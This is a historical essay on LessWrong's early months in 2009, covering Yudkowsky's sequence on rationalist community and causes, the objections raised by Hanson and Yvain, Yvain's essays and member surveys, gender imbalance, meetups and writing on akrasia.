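Yudkowsky's rule was that if a project does good overall, you shouldn't withhold your help over a flaw that isn't worth your own time to fix. If the flaw is worth your time, you should join and fix it. He allowed exceptions for bad faith and for leaders who refuse competent help. He admitted that he might be prejudiced because he spent his time "trying to herd cats".

Several commenters thought people had better reasons to hold back. One said that new groups often drift or fall into the wrong hands, so it makes sense to avoid one that already seems slightly off. Others answered that members can leave, and that someone who joins a small group early can help steer it. Another commenter thought people feared for their reputations, since anything foolish the group did could embarrass them, while staying out was always safe. A third thought people were busy with something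 better but felt guilty about saying so, and looked for faults in the project instead. On that view, the complaint about the font was an excuse, and changing the font wouldn't bring anyone in.

### Causes and money

In late March Yudkowsky argued that anyone raising help after a disaster would do better to ask the Pope to mobilise Catholics than to ask Richard Dawkins to mobilise atheists. He doubted that fear of hell was the whole reason, and thought it might matter more that churchgoers met in person and expected each other to take part. In "Church vs. Taskforce" he proposed that rationalists organise around good causes and deliberately design their groups to provide the company that churches provide only as a by-product of religion.

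People would choose different causes, and in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* Yudkowsky argued that they should cooperate. Some causes, from atheism to legalising marijuana, need supporters who reason a little better than usual. His own work was an extreme case, and he had set out to create rationalists for it first, but he accepted that many of them would never help with it. If the supporters of other causes accepted this too, each cause would lose some of the people it trained and gain some trained by others.

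They would also have to stop arguing over which cause was best, except in places set aside for it. If a group refused to mention other causes to its recruits, the shared material could leave that group out. A dollar given to one cause can't go to another, but Yudkowsky argued that people don't have a fixed sum to give. He said they keep money in separate mental accounts and like to spread their donations, so hearing about another cause may increase the total they give. His argument depends on donors behaving this way, and he had no figures on whether they do.

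His advice to individual donors was less tolerant. In "Money: The Unit of Caring" he wrote that people who want to help should usually work in their own profession and donate the money, instead of volunteering for unskilled work. For example, instead of packing boxes for an hour, an accountant who earns $60 an hour could work that hour and donate the pay, which would let a charity hire someone at $15 an hour to pack boxes for four hours.

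"Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately", posted on 1 April, argues that a donor who tries to buy warm feelings, status and results with one gift does poorly at all three. Fuzzies are the warm feelings of having helped, and utilons are units of actual good. Yudkowsky suggested helping someone in person for the feelings, supporting something glamorous for the status, and spending most of the money wherever calculation showed it would do the most good. The last suggestion seems to conflict with his request not to compare causes. The two are compatible only if donors make the calculation privately or in the places he had set aside for it.

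### Hanson's and Yvain's objections

Hanson questioned the goal of training individuals. In his March post "Rational Me or We?", he said that martial arts are useful to someone who expects to fight alone, but most people stay safe by living in peaceful societies and paying others to protect them. He thought the same was true of beliefs, and that it would be easier to design institutions that find the truth than to train everyone against every bias. In a prediction market, for example, people bet on what they know about and can rely on the market's odds for everything else.

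In another essay, *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*, Hanson suggested that people may care so much about individual rationality because they want to look rational, which is a sign of intelligence. The standard argument is that outsiders can exploit someone with inconsistent preferences, but they can exploit an inconsistent group in the same way, and few people worry about that.

Yudkowsky moved some way towards this view. In "Selecting Rationalist Groups" he described how breeders who chose the hens that laid the most eggs could end up with bullies that laid more at other hens' expense, while breeders who chose the best groups of hens got large improvements. He conceded that most of his essays were about individuals, but that rationalists' success might depend on how they performed in groups. Hanson's proposal still has a gap, because somebody has to persuade people to set up and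 use the institutions, which was the problem Yudkowsky had described in his posts on cooperation.

Yvain objected that the training didn't seem to help much. On 9 April, in "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great", he distinguished the ordinary good sense of an educated person from the further techniques taught on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, which he called x-rationality. He had gained a good deal of clarity from these techniques but could think of few practical benefits. He argued that specialists in many fields already had better methods of their own. Medicine, for example, had an enormous literature on evidence and decisions, and most doctors didn't use much of it. A doctor who studied x-rationality wouldn't necessarily be much better than the others, because medicine also takes many other skills.

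He suspected that akrasia, the site's word for failing to do what one judges best, held people back more than poor reasoning did. A commenter on *A Sense That More Is Possible* similarly argued that even a stupid person could think of fifty ways to improve their life, such as giving up smoking or studying harder, and that most would work if the person did them.

A few days before Yvain wrote, Yudkowsky had defined rationality by whether it helps people achieve their goals, in "Rationality is Systematized Winning" on 3 April. By that definition, people who lose because of their "rationality" have misunderstood it. In "The Costs of Rationality", Hanson used the word to mean believing what is true, and warned that this can make other goals harder to reach. Yudkowsky's definition rules out that conflict, but it doesn't show whether studying the techniques on LessWrong made people any better at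 winning, which was Yvain's question.

"Incremental Progress and the Valley", on 4 April, comes closer to an answer. The theorems of probability and decision theory show that a perfect reasoner does best, but not that each small improvement in reasoning brings slightly better results, so a beginner may get worse before improving. For example, someone may learn to find faults in arguments but use the skill only on opponents. Yudkowsky thought, from his limited experience, that people who got far enough could make huge gains.

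This would explain why Yvain saw so little benefit, but it would also explain almost any disappointing result. To test it, someone would have to say in advance how much training it takes to cross the valley. In a sequel, "Extreme Rationality: It Could Be Great", Yvain allowed that a better developed art might do more. Yudkowsky more or less agreed with him on akrasia. On 10 April, Yudkowsky compared methods of fighting it to a diet that worked wonderfully for some people and not at all for others, himself included, for reasons nobody understood.

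### Yudkowsky's verdict and later attempts

Yudkowsky wrote in "Less Meta", on 26 April, that the sequence had partly backfired, and he repeated this in the guide he published twelve hours later. He thought writing about the craft and the community had encouraged people to have conversations about conversation, and had made their existing achievements look small beside "grander dreams". He wanted LessWrong to return to practical advice based on experiments and sound theory.

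Three days earlier, in "Go Forth and Create the Art!", Yudkowsky had written that he had mainly developed epistemic rationality, the art of forming accurate beliefs, and that other people would have to work out how to overcome akrasia, coordinate groups, and teach and test the skills. On 27 April he announced the end of the sequences, and five minutes later he posted "Final Words", a story about a teacher's last meeting with his students in an imaginary order of rationalists.

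In November 2017 a LessWrong user published "The Craft & The Community – A Post-Mortem & Resurrection", which treated the project as dead and in need of a new start. People have continued to try. *Lsusr's Rationality Dojo* (lsusr, 2024) describes six months of running a rationality dojo. It began when lsusr met a man from an evangelical Christian background who had just discovered Yudkowsky's writing and was very confident in it. After a couple of questions, the man realised that his beliefs were full of holes. The story concerns one person and includes no comparison group.

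The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops, collected more evidence in a 2015 study by surveying participants before a workshop and again about a year later. They reported improvements in areas such as life satisfaction. The study had no control group, so the improvements could have come from other events that year or from the hopes of people who had chosen to attend. Yudkowsky had asked in 2009 for a comparison between randomly assigned groups. In early 2012, people planning a rationality curriculum were still asking LessWrong readers how to measure the skill, and two of them were trying out a daily checklist of their own habits.

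## Yvain and the other new writers

Many people wrote for the new site, though in January a reader had doubted that anyone besides Hanson and Yudkowsky would. LessWrong Wiki's *2009 Articles* lists 393 posts under 77 names from March to June, not counting imported posts and a duplicate announcement for Overcoming Bias. Yvain wrote 37 of them, more than anyone except Yudkowsky.

| 2009 | All posts | Yudkowsky | His share | Yvain | Everyone else |
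|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 132 | 33 | 25% | 21 | 78 |
| April | 146 | 35 | 24% | 8 | 103 |
| May | 67 | 8 | 12% | 5 | 54 |
| June | 48 | 4 | 8% | 3 | 41 |

Yudkowsky wrote 26 per cent of the posts up to "Final Words", which closed his sequence on 27 April, and 9 per cent of those after it. Other people also posted less, going from 111 posts in April to 44 in June, so his share fell because he cut back even more sharply. Some of them may have used up ideas they had been saving for years, or had less to reply to once he stopped posting daily. The totals are slightly too low because the wiki omits some unpopular posts, such as "Reality vs Virtual Reality", which has −12 points on GreaterWrong.

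In "Beware Trivial Inconveniences", posted on 6 May, Yvain suggested why people who had never written for Overcoming Bias were now writing for LessWrong. They could have contributed to the old blog by emailing a moderator, but he thought this small inconvenience had stopped them. His main example was internet censorship in China. He had got around it in an internet café with a free proxy, and many Chinese people could do the same, but the censorship still worked because most people wouldn't bother. Shops likewise offer a $200 rebate on an $800 television knowing that many buyers will never send in the form. He concluded that people should be suspicious when someone defends an obstacle as trivial. Having to email a moderator probably explains part of the difference between the two sites, but LessWrong also offered new writers votes and a place among other amateurs.

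Some people still hesitated to post, perhaps because they thought they weren't expert enough or feared harsh judgment. On 19 April, JulianMorrison (2009) invited them to leave unfinished ideas as comments on *The ideas you're not ready to post*. The thread now has 264 comments.

### The other new writers

Several newcomers wrote about decisions involving other minds. In "Counterfactual Mugging", on 19 March, Vladimir Nesov imagined Omega, a being that reliably predicts people's choices and never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin, gets tails and asks you for $100. It says it would have given you $10,000 if the coin had come up heads, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. Being someone who pays is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average before the toss, but once the coin has come up tails, paying only loses you $100. In August, Wei Dai, who had begun posting in April,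 proposed an approach in which an agent chooses the policy that would have been best before it learned the result, so it pays the $100.

In MBlume's "The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma" (18 April), you are one of two doctors in a village. You are sure the villagers have malaria, and your colleague is equally sure they have bird flu. You must choose between 5,000 doses for malaria and 10,000 for bird flu, while your colleague chooses between 5,000 for bird flu and 10,000 for malaria. Whatever your colleague does, you get more malaria medicine by choosing the 5,000 doses. But the village gets 10,000 malaria doses if you each choose the medicine the other believes in, and only 5,000 if you each choose the one you believe in yourself. You both want to save the same patients, so the conflict comes entirely from your disagreement about which disease they have.

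Anna Salamon argued in "Cached Selves" that people infer their own opinions partly from what they have said and done, so a careless remark can change what they later believe. Alicorn was more sympathetic to religious people than most people on the site were. In "Theism, Wednesday, and Not Being Adopted" she compared a happy believer who doesn't investigate her faith to herself, who had never checked whether she was adopted.

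The current scores of these posts are not reliable evidence of how readers received them in 2009. People are still voting on them, and "Cached Selves" has 218 points in one copy of GreaterWrong's archive and 229 in a later copy. The site has also changed its scoring so that a vote can count for more than one point, which is why "The Least Convenient Possible World", by Yvain, can have 309 points from 265 votes.

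### "Generalizing From One Example"

Yvain's best-known post from these months is *Generalizing From One Example*, published on 28 April 2009. It begins with a story from his old professor, David Berman, about a dispute in the late 1800s. Some people believed they could see vivid images in their minds, while others thought "I saw it in my mind" was only a metaphor for considering what something looked like. Yvain could hardly believe that anyone had doubted mental images, but Berman had a list of famous people who had, including leading scientists.

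The Victorian scientist Francis Galton gave people detailed questionnaires about their mental images. He asked them, for example, to picture their breakfast table and describe how bright, sharp and colourful the image was. In Yvain's account, about 5 per cent had perfect images, 3 per cent had none, and the rest fell in between. People with mental images and people without them had each assumed that everybody was like them, and they explained away the other group's reports as lies or misunderstandings. Berman called the assumption that other people's minds work like one's own the "typical mind fallacy".

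Yvain thought people made the same mistake about personality. He was very introverted, and at school other children kept interrupting his reading to drag him into rough games. He took them for bullies, because he assumed that anyone who interrupted a reader must want to annoy him. Later he realised that they had assumed he wanted to play and was too shy to ask. He also once had a noisy but very tidy housemate. She told him to relax when he asked for quiet, and he told her to relax about the mess. It hadn't occurred to him that she might need tidiness as much as he needed silence.

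Galton reported in 1880 that most of the scientists he asked had little or no mental imagery. In *Scientists Are Not Deficient in Mental Imagery* (2006), William Brewer and Marlene Schommer-Aikins re-examined his published data and found that it did not support this. They also gave his breakfast questions to modern scientists, none of whom lacked imagery completely. Yvain had mentioned in a footnote that somebody had challenged Galton's claim about scientists, but Yvain's argument required only that people differ greatly and tend to overlook their differences.

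Later research supports both. *Lives Without Imagery* (2015), by Adam Zeman, Michaela Dewar and Sergio Della Sala, introduced the word "aphantasia" for the absence of mental imagery and described 21 people who had never had any. Most had made the mistake Berman described, and discovered in their teens or twenties, through conversation or reading, that other people meant "the mind's eye" almost literally. In a 2022 study of about a thousand people, Carla Dance, Alberto Ipser and Julia Simner found that 0.8 per cent had no imagery and another 3 per cent or so had only vague or dim images. Yvain's 3 per cent is therefore too high if it counts only people with no imagery, but about right if it includes those with very weak imagery.

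People might still have similar experiences and merely describe them differently. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson tested this in *The Blind Mind* (2018) by asking people to imagine a pattern, then showing a different pattern to each eye. People usually see one pattern at a time, and most are more likely to see the one they have just imagined. Fifteen people who said they had aphantasia showed almost no such effect, which makes it much less likely that they were only describing similar experiences differently.

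Yvain used anecdotes to extend the idea from imagery to personality, but psychologists had already found something similar. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, students who agreed to walk around wearing an advertising board guessed that 62 per cent of others would agree too, while those who refused guessed 33 per cent. Robyn Dawes later pointed out that this isn't always an error, because someone who knows nothing else about a group can reasonably treat their own reaction as evidence. The people in Yvain's examples went wrong by continuing to trust that evidence after others had said they were different.

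Readers objected most strongly to a passage in which Yvain used pick-up artists' beliefs about women as evidence. One said that this was very poor evidence, especially in an essay about misunderstanding other minds. Another told him to keep such material on his own blog. Yvain replied that he wrote for his blog much more often, but that the posts there were worse. In March 2012 a writer at the economics site Econlib (2012) quoted the essay's main argument at length and said Yvain had applied it "expertly".

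### How Yvain argued

Yvain often took a striking finding or puzzle, gave it a memorable name, and applied it to ordinary disagreements. "The Apologist and the Revolutionary" (11 March) starts with stroke patients who deny that their left arm is paralysed, a condition called anosognosia. Some insist that the arm belongs to someone else. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran proposed that the brain's left hemisphere fits new facts into existing beliefs, while the right detects when they no longer fit. Yvain called the left hemisphere the apologist and the right the revolutionary. In this theory, a stroke that damages the right hemisphere leaves the left producing excuses unchecked. When doctors squirted cold water into one patient's left ear, she admitted that her arm had been paralysed for days, but hours later she denied both the paralysis and the admission. Yvain wondered whether healthy people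 refuse to change their minds for a similar reason.

The evidence for this last step was thin in 2009, coming from a few patients with brain damage. Ryan McKay and colleagues tested a related idea in 2013 by putting cold water in the ears of 31 healthy adults. People gave higher estimates of their own risk of illness with water in the left ear, but not the right. The study was small and concerned optimism about health, so it doesn't show that the treatment would help anyone abandon a cherished theory.

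"The Least Convenient Possible World" (14 March) is about people who avoid a question by attacking its details. In one example, a doctor could save ten patients by killing a healthy traveller for organs. Someone may answer that the patients' bodies would reject the organs, which is a good practical point but doesn't settle whether the killing would be wrong if they didn't. Yvain advised people to imagine the world in which their favourite excuse fails. Someone who refuses to give most of their money to the poor on the grounds that aid doesn't work would imagine that it certainly does. If they still wouldn't give, the effectiveness of aid was never their real reason.

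This is a good way to find out why someone holds an opinion, but less reliable for deciding what to do. The inconvenient world may differ so much from the real one that people's intuitions about it are of little use, and a rule such as "doctors must not kill patients" may be right partly because doctors can never be certain of the outcome.

### Who the readers were

Yvain also ran the site's first broad survey of its members. He posted requests for participants on 26 April and 3 May, and published the answers later in May in *Survey Results* (2009). Of the 166 respondents, 160 were male, 5 were female, and one did not say. Their median age was 25, and 148 of the 158 who gave their race were white.

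Of the 138 who gave usable answers about politics, 62 were libertarians, 53 liberals, 17 socialists and 6 conservatives. About 85 per cent of those who answered on religion were atheists. Of the 128 who described their moral views, 94 were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Yvain counted 15 as deontologists, who judge actions by rules or duties, and 5 wrote in virtue ethics. The other 14 didn't believe in morality.

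On the Singularity, 85 of the 114 people with an opinion preferred Yudkowsky's version to Hanson's. The median guess for when it might happen was 2067, but the mean was the year 9899 because one person had answered 100,000. Respondents gave humanity a median 80 per cent chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than nine-tenths of people. Asked about Nesov's puzzle, 53 of 124 people said they would pay Omega.

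One question tested how well people knew the limits of their knowledge. They guessed when Edison patented the light bulb, then estimated the chance that their guess was within five years. The average estimate was 27 per cent, and 30 per cent were right, which would be excellent calibration if nobody had looked up the answer. Yvain suspected that several people might have, because they gave the exact year with complete confidence. He was also careful about correlations, because he had tested a couple of hundred and about ten would appear significant by chance at the usual threshold of one in twenty.

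Yvain's survey covered only people who liked the site enough to answer questions about it. Salamon's questionnaire in April had 234 responses, so Yvain missed at least some readers. His respondents had spent an average of 13.6 months in the community, although LessWrong was less than three months old. Many must have come from Overcoming Bias, so the new site had turned existing readers into writers more than it had attracted new readers.

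The lack of variety worried one commenter, who thought most members worked in computing or engineering and might become an echo chamber. The commenter feared that people used to designed systems would expect the rest of the world to follow a plan too, and said that brilliant scientists often became cranks outside their own fields. When someone replied that the history of science didn't show this, the commenter admitted relying on a couple of cases and some anecdotes, and being an example of the problem.

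### "Of Gender and Rationality"

Yudkowsky had already noticed how few women took part. In "Of Gender and Rationality", on 16 April, he argued that probability theory and decision theory are the same for everyone, so the imbalance needed another explanation. He suggested nine possible causes and ways to deal with them. The post now has 361 comments, more than "Well-Kept Gardens".

The survey measured the gender imbalance among people willing to answer, but it didn't show which explanation was right. If LessWrong had inherited the imbalance from programming and the other fields its readers came from, the remedy would be to advertise elsewhere. If women were reading but found the discussions unpleasant, advertising would bring in more people who then left. To tell these apart, someone would have needed to count the women who visited the site and didn't stay.

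Some evidence suggested that the discussions put women off. In June one user addressed a post about choosing a mate to "the men here". In July Alicorn complained, in "Sayeth the Girl", that men on LessWrong wrote about women as things to obtain, as if no women were reading. She cited Yvain's survey.

Yvain's next survey, in 2011, had 1,090 respondents, of whom 89 per cent were male. At the same proportion, the 166 respondents in 2009 would have included about 18 who were not men, but there were only 6. The difference is too large to be due to chance alone, but neither sample was random, so the share of men on the site may have changed less than the share in the surveys.

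### May and June

MBlume started "Welcome to Less Wrong!" on 16 April so that newcomers could introduce themselves, and the thread eventually reached 2,000 comments. By then, several users had proposed a wiki. Yudkowsky suggested using it for the concepts that posts introduced, and it opened on 6 May. The author counts are based on the wiki's list of 2009 posts, which has a column for the concepts in each post.

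Readers of Overcoming Bias had held meetups before, and LessWrong made them easier to announce. Salamon advertised one in the San Francisco Bay Area on 29 March, the day it took place. A user called taw organised the first London meetup in early April, and others followed in May and June. The London group tried "paranoid debating", a game in which people agree on an estimate while one of them secretly tries to mislead the rest. MBlume arranged a meetup in Santa Barbara in April. LessWrong also had online social threads. One commenter on the *Off Topic Discussion Thread April 2009* saw them as a chance for people "too sparsely distributed to meetup" to get to know each other.

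Akrasia became a regular subject, as Yvain's essay on "extreme rationality" had suggested it should. In March ciphergoth had introduced readers to the psychiatrist George Ainslie's theory that people discount future rewards hyperbolically. In the theory's simplest form, a reward worth A that arrives after D days feels worth A/(1 + kD) now, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, and you can have a reward of 50 on one day or 100 five days later. Ten days before the smaller reward, they feel worth 50/11 = 4.5 and 100/16 = 6.3, so you plan to wait. When the smaller reward arrives, they feel worth 50 and 100/6 = 16.7, so you take it.

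Ainslie thought people could resist temptation by treating each choice as a precedent for all similar choices, which puts many future rewards at stake instead of one. Yvain described trying this on himself in "Applied Picoeconomics" on 17 June. Other users exchanged tricks in a May thread, and Yudkowsky contributed "Willpower Hax #487". Almost all of this was personal experience. A method that seemed to work for its inventor might have worked because it was new, and people whose methods failed had less reason to write a post.

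Users began posting about AI again after the ban on discussing it expired at the end of April. On 22 May a user called Roko posted "Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet", named after the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films. In June cousin_it proposed rebuilding EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that could change its own rules for finding ideas, and rwallace argued in "Why safety is not safe" that holding back technology was also dangerous. Judging by their titles, five of the 48 posts in June were about AI, the Singularity or making people more intelligent, three of them by Roko. His "Intelligence enhancement as existential risk mitigation" has 244 comments on GreaterWrong, the second most of any post from the first half of June, after taw's "Post Your Utility Function" with 280.
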